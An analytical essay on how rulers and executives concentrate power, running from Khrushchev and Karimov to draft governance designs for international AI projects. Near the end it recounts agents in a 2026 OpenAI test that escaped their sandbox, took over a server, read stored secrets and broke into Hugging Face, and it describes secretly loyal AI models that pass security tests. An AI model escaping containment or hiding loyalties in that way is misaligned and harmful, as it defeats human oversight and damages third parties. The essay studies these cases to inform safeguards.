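*Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), measures how often rulers get that far. For each year of 280 regimes, it records eight signs that the ruler had gained power at his colleagues' expense, such as personal control of the security police, of senior appointments or of the party's executive committee. A statistical model combines the eight signs into an index from 0 (least personal power) to 1 (most).

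About 41% of the first leaders of these regimes increased their personal power within three years. Their chances depended on how united their colleagues had been before the group took power. No direct measures of unity exist, so the three political scientists used two indirect ones, which were whether the group already had a political party and whether its military was badly divided. They inferred that the military was divided if a junior officer led the coup or if the army had let a popular uprising succeed.

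| What the first leader faced | Share who gained personal power within three years | Average rise in the index after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A party that existed before the takeover | 32% | 0.09 |
| No such party | 47% | 0.16 |
| A more united military | 38% | 0.12 |
| A highly divided military | 54% | 0.23 |

United colleagues did better, but about a third of the leaders who faced an established party still gained power at its expense. Early gains also tended to last. First leaders who scored in the top third of the index in their first three years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 years for those in the bottom third. Some of that gap may exist because able politicians are good at both gathering and keeping power.

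These are crude measures of unity, because a group with its own party may also differ from one without it in age, ideology or foreign backing. But Geddes and colleagues measured unity before the takeover, so the ruler's later behaviour cannot have caused it.

Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan shows how a weak leader can escape the control of his backers. Regional clans backed him as the Communist Party's leader because he had no following of his own and they distrusted one another. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, he banned the party, which had been the clans' main means of influencing appointments. He then abolished the vice-presidency, held by his chief rival, whom the other clans did not defend. In the mid-1990s he created a second security service so that the two could report on each other. In 1998 he dismissed the most powerful clan leader. An assassination attempt followed,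 which people attributed to that leader, and Karimov reinstated him within months. The other clans could not make a comparable threat and lost one post after another. Karimov ruled until he died in 2016.

The clans were strong individually, but that didn't help them, because they never acted together. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain*, a later study of elites in dictatorships, finds more generally that the cohesion of a ruler's colleagues helps to explain why some dictators rule as they please and why weak colleagues can sometimes restrain a strong ruler. A large group can also find it harder to act. All members gain if somebody stands up to the ruler, but only that person runs the risk, so each has a reason to wait for another.

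### Khrushchev's colleagues, 1957 and 1964

The Presidium, the small committee that led the Soviet Communist Party, decided by vote. On 18 June 1957, a few years before Khrushchev told the UN that no single man could be trusted to run it, seven of the Presidium's eleven full members moved to dismiss him as First Secretary. They included the prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, and Vyacheslav Molotov, long Stalin's foreign minister. According to the encyclopedia entry *Anti-Party Group*, they counted on the usual practice, in which the Presidium chose its leader and the much larger Central Committee simply approved the choice.

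Khrushchev insisted that the Central Committee should decide. While the Presidium argued, the KGB and the army brought Central Committee members to Moscow. The committee met from 22 to 29 June, kept Khrushchev in office and condemned his opponents as an "anti-Party group". Its decree, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'* (1957), names only three of the seven full Presidium members who had moved against him: Molotov, Georgy Malenkov and Lazar Kaganovich. Leaving out the other four hid from the public that a majority of the Presidium had turned against him.

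Khrushchev won partly because, as First Secretary, he had a large say in choosing the regional party chiefs, many of whom sat on the Central Committee. His plan to move control of industry to the regions had also pleased them. The CIA memorandum *The Khrushchev Purge* calls the committee "Khrushchev-packed".

Khrushchev also had the support of the people who controlled aircraft and weapons. The Cold War International History Project, which publishes documents from communist archives, describes the result as uncertain until the session opened. By the third day, it was clear that the army and the security services were with him. Historians disagree about whose help mattered most. Abramova, in *The Military Factor in Internal Political Struggle in the USSR*, gives the key role to the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov. *She Saved Him* argues that historians have overlooked Ekaterina Furtseva,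 who ran the party in Moscow. Neither Zhukov nor Furtseva had a full vote in the Presidium at the time.

Khrushchev made Zhukov a full member of the Presidium as a reward, then dismissed him in October, probably because a marshal who had rescued him could also remove him. In December 1958 he replaced the head of the KGB, Ivan Serov, with Alexander Shelepin. According to *Malenkov and the Anti-Party Group*, most accounts say he expected Shelepin to be as pliant as Serov and less disreputable. He also replaced Bulganin as prime minister. By then he controlled appointments, the government and the security services, and by Svolik's logic his colleagues should have been helpless.

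Six years later Khrushchev's colleagues removed him without violence. Leonid Brezhnev, whom Khrushchev had promoted to full membership of the Presidium in 1957, led the plot with Nikolai Podgorny. Shelepin and his successor as head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny, also took part. The plotters spent months sounding out Central Committee members, so this time Khrushchev could not turn to the Committee to overrule the Presidium. In October 1964 they called him back from holiday on the Black Sea. The Presidium turned on him almost unanimously, and the Central Committee accepted his resignation the next day.

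The regional chiefs who had saved Khrushchev in 1957 were his appointees, and they had been loyal while his success was good for them. Then he threatened their jobs. In 1961 he put through party rules that forced out a share of every party committee at each election, with exceptions for leaders of recognised authority. The next year he split most regional party organisations into separate branches for industry and farming, which halved many chiefs' territory.

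The case gives reason to hope that colleagues can stop a leader, since a majority that at first controlled neither appointments nor the police eventually gained control of both. But this took seven years and depended on Khrushchev's mistakes. He also had less to fear from losing office than most dictators, and he received a pension and a house outside Moscow. Geddes and colleagues report that a fifth of dictators go to prison or die violently within a year of losing office, which gives dictators a strong reason to hold on to power.

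Afterwards the Central Committee resolved that one person should not again be both party leader and prime minister. Brezhnev took only the party post, which he kept until he died in 1982. He gradually became dominant anyway, although he consulted his colleagues more than Khrushchev had. In their first three years, a regime's later leaders typically gain less than half as much personal power as its first leader did. Geddes et al. attribute this to the later leaders' colleagues having learned from earlier struggles.

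### Seven equals in Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Council has governed Switzerland since 1848 with seven members of equal rank. The two chambers of parliament jointly elect each member in a separate secret ballot for a four-year term. Nobody can dismiss a member during the term, and parliament has refused to re-elect a sitting member only four times, most recently Christoph Blocher in 2007. Each member runs a government department, but the council makes its main decisions together, by majority if it has to vote. Each year parliament elects one of the seven as president, who cannot serve two years in a row. The president chairs the meetings and has a second vote in a tie, but cannot give the others orders or reassign their departments.

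No member has ever come close to dominating the council. The most serious known breach of collective rule was in 1917, when Arthur Hoffmann, who ran foreign affairs, acted without telling his colleagues and used a Swiss socialist in Petrograd to explore a separate peace between Germany and Russia. A Swedish newspaper published his telegram, the Allies were furious, and he resigned within days. A member who runs a department can therefore act alone for a time, even on a council of equals, because the others see mainly what the department sends them. A leak stopped Hoffmann, though his colleagues and parliament were then free to abandon him.

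This long record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Swiss council controls little that one member could seize. Most police officers work for the cantons, the states that make up the federation. Parliament, not the council, elects a commanding general, and does so only when war threatens. Citizens can also overturn laws by referendum. Switzerland might have stayed free of strongmen even with a single president.

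### Uruguay's nine

Uruguay copied the Swiss design without most of the conditions that surrounded it in Switzerland. In 1952, TIME counted the two as the only countries with an executive council and a rotating chair. According to Infoplease's *Uruguay, country, South America*, the reform carried out an idea of José Batlle y Ordóñez, a former president who had wanted an executive council to prevent another *caudillo*, or strongman, from taking power.

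In an earlier attempt, from 1919, a council shared power with a president, who kept control of foreign affairs, the army and the police. When the Depression came, President Gabriel Terra found the arrangement unworkable, and in 1933 he closed parliament and abolished the council, which did not control the police.

The constitution of 1952 therefore abolished the presidency and gave all executive power to a nine-member National Council of Government. According to Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress, six seats went to the leading faction of the majority party and three to the party that came second. The council's presidency rotated each year among the majority members. Public support was thin from the start. According to Country Studies' *The Constitution*, fewer than half of the 1.1 million voters took part in the plebiscite of December 1951, and the proposal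 passed by a small margin.

Nobody took over Uruguay's council in its 15 years. But it governed badly when earnings from wool and meat exports fell and inflation rose. According to Infoplease, factionalism and apathy within the council hindered action on the country's problems. Politicians from both parties came to agree, and TIME's *Uruguay* reported that in 1966, 62% of voters backed a return to one president. The new constitution also gave the executive more powers and extended its term to five years.

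The council probably did not cause the decline. The slump in exports would have hurt any government, and inflation passed 100% in 1967, the first year under the new president. The single presidency also failed to protect the country from the danger Batlle had feared. In June 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry closed parliament with the army's help, and Uruguay was under military rule until 1985. Presidents therefore ended constitutional government twice in 40 years, and the council never did. But a guerrilla war had brought the army into politics by 1973, and a divided council might have been no better at keeping it out.

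### Appointments, police and rotation

The rulers who overcame their colleagues in these cases controlled the police or the army, or had their support when it mattered. Terra and Karimov did, and so did Khrushchev in 1957, but he lost in 1964 when the security service changed sides. A majority cannot enforce its vote against someone with armed support. Switzerland avoids this problem by keeping most armed force outside the federal executive's control.

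Rotating the chair makes it harder for one person to take over, but rotating only the leader's colleagues can strengthen the leader. Swiss and Uruguayan members took turns in the chair, so no one held it long enough to expand its power. Karimov stayed in office but moved his ministers and governors often so that none of them could build a following. Khrushchev's 1961 rules would have had the same effect on party officials. Colleagues who serve short terms under a permanent head are in a poor position to resist. The IMF's directors, who leave after about two years, have the same problem.

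An outside power base helps a member to resist, as the ECB's governors show, but Karimov's clans had strong ones and still did not stop him. A member with such a base tends to protect himself rather than his colleagues, as the clan leader whom Karimov reinstated did. To protect the whole executive, members have to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this can happen where members are used to meeting and deciding together, because a head who postpones a regular meeting or reverses a joint decision then gives them an obvious signal to resist together.

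Control of appointments mattered in nearly every case, because a head who appoints his colleagues decides who could later vote against him.

### How much do extra members protect, and what do they cost?

A member is "captured" if he or she will vote to help somebody take over, whether from ambition, fear or bribery. If each member has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others, then a single head is captured 10% of the time. By the earlier calculation for abuses, a majority of a three-member body is captured 2.8% of the time, and a majority of a nine-member body about 0.09% of the time. On these assumptions, a captured majority of nine is over 100 times less likely than a captured single head.

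Now let the chair of the nine choose some of the others, and let those appointees always vote as the chair does.

| Appointees who follow the chair | Votes the chair controls | Chance that a majority of nine is captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.09% |
| One | 2 | 0.27% |
| Two | 3 | 1.1% |
| Three | 4 | 4.1% |
| Four | 5 | 10% |

If the chair has four loyal appointees, an executive of nine is no safer than a single head. Three loyal appointees remove most of the protection, because a captured chair then needs only one more vote from the five independent members. In an executive of three, one loyal appointee brings the risk back to 10%. These figures assume that appointees always stay loyal, which Brezhnev did not. The power to dismiss members works in much the same way, so the growth of the Commission president's powers matters even though all 27 members still have equal votes.

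Independence can also fail without any appointments. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some pressure that wins over every member at once, such as a threat from a powerful government, and that each member's total risk of being won over is still 10%. A majority of nine is then won over about 5% of the time, and adding more members cannot reduce that below 5%.

A two-member executive is a poor choice, since neither member can outvote the other. DeChurch, Lungeanu and colleagues (2025), in *When Two is Too Many and Not Enough*, studied 13 NASA crews on simulated space missions and the rulers of the Roman Empire from 32 BCE to 491 CE. They found that the number of leaders strongly affected whether shared leadership lasted, and their title suggests that two is the troublesome number. A pattern shared by such different groups is interesting, though 13 crews is a small sample.

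Rules that protect against a takeover also block some decisions. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each member independently refuses a sensible proposal 20% of the time.

| Executive and decision rule | Chance that it is captured | Chance that a sensible proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 10% | 20% |
| Three members, majority | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Three members, unanimity | 0.1% | 48.8% |
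| Nine members, majority | 0.09% | 2.0% |
| Nine members, six votes needed | 0.006% | 8.6% |
| Nine members, unanimity | practically zero | 86.6% |

If the members are independent, a majority vote among nine members is about as safe against capture as giving each of three members a veto, and it blocks far fewer sensible proposals. Requiring six votes of nine makes capture much rarer still, and it blocks fewer sensible proposals than a single head does. Requiring unanimity blocks many sensible proposals however many members there are.

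Six of the nine members of Uruguay's council came from one party and three from its rival. If the three always refuse, a proposal needs five of the other six votes to pass by simple majority, and it fails 34% of the time, compared with 2% if all nine vote independently. If the rule requires six votes, any member of the majority can block the proposal, and it fails 74% of the time. Members who vote on instructions from a party or bloc can bring back much of the paralysis that made other states refuse the troika, even when nobody has a formal veto.

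## Who would run a joint AI project under the current proposals?

Several research groups have drafted designs for an international AI body, some as treaty articles with exact voting shares. The drafts mostly cover how member governments would vote. They contain much less about the person or group that would run the organisation from day to day, and the most detailed plan for building advanced AI does not specify who that would be.

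### Governors but no director

That plan is "Intelsat for AGI", by the research organisation Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, more cheaply than they can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a work in progress, and its author expects to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics".

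The project would have nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes", which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on a board of governors, with no director under it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out.

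The head of the hired company would therefore be the closest thing to an executive. That person would answer to the company's own board, and the plan has no rules for appointing or dismissing them. The governors would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was in 2023, because they could hire a different company and the project would own the models. But the researchers would still work for the hired company.

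The governors' votes would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, meaning those that have agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The introduction to Forethought's series of research notes defends "letting the US call the shots day to day" as more feasible and less bureaucratic. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought presents these conditions as the real limits on American power.

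How far the two-thirds vote limits the United States depends on whether shares without votes count towards the total and whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The plan leaves both points unclear. Forethought ties votes to equity, which suggests that the 10% carries votes, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The table assumes that only shares with votes count, which fits the draft treaty's term "vote share".

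| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% carry votes? | US share of the votes | US and the other eight founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Governments | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies and individuals | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies and individuals | No | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies and individuals, whose shares carry no vote, buy all 23%, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes on its own. It reaches two-thirds once 22% of the equity has no vote, because its 52% is two-thirds of the remaining 78%. If the reserved 10% doesn't vote either, that happens once private buyers hold 12 of the 23 points. The United States might even start with two-thirds, since nobody owns the 23% on the first day, and lose it only as other governments bought in.

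If governments buy all the equity and all of it carries votes, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision, out of the 48 that other countries would hold. The other eight founders could just supply them, bringing the total to 67%, a third of a point more than necessary. Those eight would have just under two points each on average, so one dissenting founder could block a major decision unless governments outside the group helped to pass it.

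The founders' consent is the more reliable check because it doesn't depend on who buys shares. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five of the other eight. However, the draft treaty in the appendix requires only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' consent. Under that text, if only voting shares count, the United States alone could choose the company, deploy a model, release its weights, decide which countries are in good standing and amend the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, because the appendix is supposed to spell out the same plan, but it would defeat one of the plan's main purposes, which is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

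Forethought also suggests physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. Of these safeguards, the draft treaty includes only the location of the computing power. If one founder could use a kill switch alone, each of the nine could stop the project, which is a stronger veto than any in the voting rules.

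Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the allies to have even less formal power. He proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, and considered three voting rules: consensus, one vote per state, and votes partly weighted by contributions, as at the IMF. He thought each risked gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He thought the US government would more likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, who could complain or leave.

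Belfield thought this would still be safer than a purely American project. The US government kept the Manhattan Project secret from the vice-president and Congress, and allies had no part in its decisions. In a joint project, people would have to produce evidence and discuss it with outsiders, which in his view makes it less likely that one person takes a very risky decision.

The right to leave protects allies less as the project succeeds. Before a model exists, a departing ally takes away money, chips and talent that the project needs. Once a model exists, the project keeps it when an ally leaves. Belfield also notes that the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, which already removes Belfield's worry that it could lose an ordinary vote. Allies would therefore do better under Forethought's plan,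 provided that the treaty includes the requirement for the founders' consent.

### A college that one member can overrule

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, does specify an executive. It proposes a mainly European laboratory with five directors: an Executive Director and directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. The Executive Director would have "overriding power" and could appoint and dismiss the other four, so this is a single head with deputies rather than a college, although the five would be "collectively responsible for all internal decisions". The Executive Director would have more power over the other directors than the president of the European Commission has over the commissioners, since the president can dismiss commissioners but can't overrule a majority of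 them.

Petropoulos and colleagues give efficiency as the reason, because the Executive Director must be able to assemble a team. They also want to keep member states out of daily decisions, since countries with a say over individual programmes might favour their own industries. The researchers think political interference has damaged the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council. Their model is the European Space Agency, where the council sets strategy and the director general runs operations. The directors could not add layers of management without the states' permission, so the people running research programmes would keep their freedom.

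A board outside the team of directors would provide the checks on the Executive Director. It would appoint the Executive Director, replace them if necessary and approve the largest decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Each state would nominate one political representative, whom the board would have to approve by a supermajority. Votes could depend partly on each country's investment. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that governments will seek influence over AI anyway, and that it is better for them to do so openly than behind a neutral front.

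Two boards of experts would support the representatives. One, free from management's influence, would audit the laboratory and publish some of its findings. The other would advise on training and releasing larger models, and would check whether the laboratory followed its safety rules. The IMF's directors had nothing comparable, since nearly all their papers came from the managing director's staff.

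The governance chapter doesn't specify how long the Executive Director would serve or what majority would be needed to dismiss them. The director of security and the outside experts would share responsibility for enforcing the safety rules, but the Executive Director could dismiss the director of security at any time.

The proposal is also unclear about who must approve the plan for adding checks as AI becomes more capable. The experts would decide in advance which capabilities should trigger which new checks. One passage requires both the states' board and the Executive Director to approve the plan, while another gives the board alone the final word. If the Executive Director's approval is necessary, the Director could block tighter limits on the office just when more capable models had made those limits more important.

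The proposal closest to a real college is by Joel Christoph of the European University Institute. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a UN body that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate a joint research programme. An Executive Council would lead it, with members from the leading AI nations, the private sector and, in rotation, other regions. Members would serve three-year terms, at most two in a row, and would decide by qualified majority, without vetoes, to prevent gridlock.

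Christoph does not say how large the council would be or what majority it would need, and he names no director-general. No member could give the others orders. But unlike European commissioners, the members would represent countries and companies, so the leaders of AI firms could help decide how strictly to enforce the rules against their own firms.

Christoph's voting rules for the assembly that elects the council also need work. A country with advanced AI would start with 100 votes and others with 50 or 25, and some would get additional votes. Critical decisions need two-thirds of all votes, but no member or coalition may have more than 40%. Any group large enough to pass a critical decision would break that limit, so the rule makes sense only if "coalition" means a standing bloc, and somebody would have to decide which countries form one. A bloc with 40% could also stop every critical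 decision, since that takes just over a third of the votes.

### Who could remove the head?

The most exact rules for removing a head come from drafts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, for a body that would halt advanced AI development. MIRI believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. The body's head would mainly monitor chips and training runs, and so would have less power to misuse than the head of a joint AI project, but the same rules could work in either.

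A draft proposal on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would have a 15-member council oversee an International Superintelligence Agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and ten other states would serve two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. The council would appoint a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them by a two-thirds majority.

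Recalling the Director-General takes ten votes when all 15 members vote, so the five permanent members couldn't block a recall that the other ten supported. The draft is less clear about meetings where some members are absent. The quorum is ten, so seven states could remove the Director-General if two-thirds of the votes cast is enough.

The Director-General would also have emergency powers. If delay would be dangerous, he or she could immediately change the limit on the size of training runs, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, by a majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The draft does not prohibit a Director-General from issuing the same change again on the 31st day, though a council that objected could recall the Director-General.

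MIRI's later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has a very different council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. The Director-General has the same term and emergency powers. The council can still recall the Director-General, but the article does not specify the majority required. The draft's general rule is that all "proactive" council decisions need consensus.

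A recall is presumably proactive, since it changes who is in charge. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement supports this reading, describing the council as acting "by unanimous consensus". If so, either country could keep a Director-General in office against the other's wishes until the term ended. The two would also have to agree on a successor, and the article doesn't provide for an acting head if they can't.

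Scher and colleagues built the council around the two leading AI powers because no agreement would work without them. They also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. Each country could veto any decision of the Director-General's staff, so a head whom only one side trusted could do little against the other. This is close to the guarantee Khrushchev wanted for his bloc in 1960. The drafters expect the council may grow, and each new member with a veto would make it harder for the council to act.

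A veto doesn't help against a Director-General who fails to act, for instance by not ordering a pause in a suspicious training run. Scher and colleagues reduce this danger by requiring larger training runs to have written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and by having both countries continue to collect their own intelligence.

Deadlock could also weaken the ban on dangerous training. The agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training. If researchers found a method that made much smaller runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the limit at once, but the old limit would return after 30 days if either government withheld its approval. With the 15-member council, eight votes would be enough to keep the lower limit.

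| Proposal | Head, or nearest equivalent | Term | Who chooses and who removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Head of the hired company | None given | The company's own board; the governors can only change companies |
| Petropoulos and colleagues' "CERN for AI" | Executive Director | None given | The board of member states, by a majority not given |
| Christoph's AI organisation | Executive Council | Three years, at most two in a row | The general assembly elects the members |
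| MIRI's 15-member council | Director-General | Four years, renewable once | The council, by two-thirds |
| MIRI's US–China council | Director-General | Four years, renewable once | The United States and China, apparently only together |

### A company, or no project at all

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that an international organisation could run a joint AI project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) observes that many such bodies are slow and that none runs a frontier AI project. He prefers a company whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy, possibly with a limit such as 20% for any one country. He argues that property rights are old and well tested, unlike a new governance scheme for AGI, and that powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. In a *Preamble for LessWrong*,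 he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with very high conviction.

Bostrom's choice of share classes matters most for who is in charge. In his example, one class carries one vote per share, another ten and a third 1,000, and the third could go to "key parties" as founder shares. If founders held 1% of the company's shares, all in the third class, and everybody else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. They could then replace the board that was supposed to supervise them. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be spread widely, but he sets no limit for individuals like the one he suggests for countries.

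He wants a stronger board that would meet more often and have its own means of oversight, and the host government could still stop an unsafe product. But his twelve-point sketch doesn't cover how the company would choose or dismiss a chief executive. He also wants governments to promise not to nationalise the company and to make seizing it as difficult as possible. Those promises would protect foreign shareholders, but they would also protect a chief executive who had taken control of the company, because they close off one of the last ways for outsiders to remove that person.

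Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to joint projects. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that a project that pooled the world's best researchers would have the same problem whoever ran it. Forethought answers that a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down at critical moments, and that even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. The two sides disagree about how hard the technical problem is. If months are enough to solve it, who can order a pause is among the most important questions about the executive, but if it takes decades, a better executive for the laboratory won't help much.

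Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, also favours pooling, but would start with security and safety research and only later combine the members' work on more capable models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he writes that a badly designed project could concentrate power and "make things much worse". He also accepts that it could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. His remedy is to keep the models in one project but spread the decisions about them, with more people having to agree as the stakes rise.

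Brundage doesn't specify an executive. He says only that outsiders should be confident that the project would replace its "leader(s)" if necessary after a security or integrity failure, which leaves open whether there would be one or several. He also raises an objection to vetoes that is missing from the other proposals. A country or company with a secret AI project of its own could use its vote to slow the joint one down while it caught up. It would gain from any delay, even one it justified on reasonable grounds, so a single-member veto would be most dangerous if such a member held it. Brundage suggests that people chosen by lot, who would have no rival project to protect, make some of the decisions.

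## Which powers could one person hold in a joint AI project, and which need several?

Most of these proposals put one person or body in charge of the whole project, but a treaty could divide an executive's powers among different people. Who should hold a power depends on how quickly its holder has to act, how much harm a delay would do, and how much harm the holder could do by abusing it. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

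| Power | Time available | Harm of delay | Harm of abuse | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run or cutting network access | Minutes to hours | Severe if a model is escaping control or someone is stealing it | Small at first, but grows if the halt lasts | Any one of many people, for a short time |
| Starting a large training run | Weeks | Usually small | Large, since a model may be dangerous before its training ends | Several, by more than a simple majority |
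| Releasing the weights or copying them elsewhere | Weeks or months | Small | Permanent | Several, by the highest majority |
| Setting what the model values and whom it obeys | Weeks or months | Small, except when correcting a dangerous fault | Very large and hard to notice | Several, in a text that all members can read |
| Using the strongest models inside the project | Hours to days | Moderate, because the research depends on them | Very large | One person, for purposes that several have approved |
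| Hiring and dismissing security and audit staff | Weeks | Small, if a deputy can step in | Weakens the checks on all the other powers | Several |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) has the most detailed plan for dividing these powers, though it is designed for a project under the US government alone. A board of technical experts would approve a model at four kinds of checkpoint: before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Approving the next step would take a supermajority of the board, while easily reversed decisions, such as adopting a new test, would need only a simple majority.

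Planning a very large training run takes months, so a board that needs a week to vote delays the project little. But if a rival is only three months behind, a month of argument uses up a third of the lead, and the director will press for the power to decide alone. This would be less of a problem for a joint project that includes most of the leading AI countries.

Power over security staff is harder to assign. A director who suspects the head of security of spying can't wait weeks for a vote, so one person should be able to suspend access at once. But a director who wanted to steal the weights would also suspend the head of security first. A treaty could allow the suspension but have a deputy already chosen by the board take over automatically.

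### Did deliberation slow the response in July 2026?

The main argument for giving one person emergency powers is that there may be no time for a meeting. This argument can be tested against an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

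OpenAI later published a technical report with times in UTC. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 5 July | 8 days | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the tests need not stop. After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a server, and shut it down. |
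| 7 to 8 July | At most a day | The tests resumed, and agents reached the internet just after midnight. |
| 8 to 19 July | 11½ days | The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. |
| 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | A new alert went off, and OpenAI's responders investigated and began stopping the tests. |
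| 20 to 29 July | 9 days | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and began containing them. It reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. |

The agents had internet access for about 50 times as long as OpenAI took to act on the 19 July alert. If a committee had deliberated for another day before acting, the time from the escape to the first stop would have grown by less than a tenth. Faster deliberation that day could not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack on it had ended six days before the alert.

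The five and a half hours still mattered to OpenAI, because the agents read 956 stored secrets in its own systems during that time. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also describes this breach. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone waiting for a vote or for the chief executive's approval. Responders seem to have spent the time working out what the alert meant.

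Two earlier decisions probably did more harm than any slowness. The first was the advice on 27 June to let the tests continue, and the second was to resume them on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. An internal team had already seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Stopping in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out through a different weakness in July. But resuming the tests was a decision to start something, and OpenAI had time to ask more people first.

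The people who could have connected these signs needed to hear about them sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an American precedent, the CRITIC system, which carries urgent warnings to the president. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A committee that learns of a danger after one hour can debate for eight and still decide as early as a single head who learns of it after nine.

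Both companies have since changed their rules. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face promises that a serious alert will reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attack's weekend timing had been a problem. At OpenAI, monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

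This is one incident at a company with one chief executive, so it can't show how a college would have handled it. It does suggest that the people on call should hold emergency powers, whether they report to one director or several. OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause or isolate an activity and who may approve its return, so this was apparently not clear enough before.

A more dangerous emergency could unfold faster. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a model that improves itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, which she calls speculative but hard to rule out. A director with sole authority could do little more than a committee in that case, and the only remedy would be an automatic stop that people had agreed on beforehand.

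### A staff that would not refuse

Past leaders of governments and organisations needed other people to carry out abuses, and those people could refuse. Khrushchev kept his post in 1957 because the army and the KGB were willing to bring his supporters to Moscow. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

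Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, analysts, hackers and officials, a very small group or even one person could take over a state, including an established democracy.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials, and each has a 20% chance of refusing or alerting somebody, independently of the others. All 20 go along only 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of the time. If AI does the work of 18 of them, the plot needs only two people, who both go along 64% of the time. (Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so the first figure is probably too low, but the gap would still be large.)

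Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen, which correspond to powers in the table:

- A leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. In a joint AI project, this is the power to set whom the model obeys.
- Somebody inside an AI project secretly trains a model to be loyal to them. The model passes its security tests and later acts on that loyalty, perhaps after an army has built it into its weapons. Auditors would have to find this, so it matters who can dismiss them.
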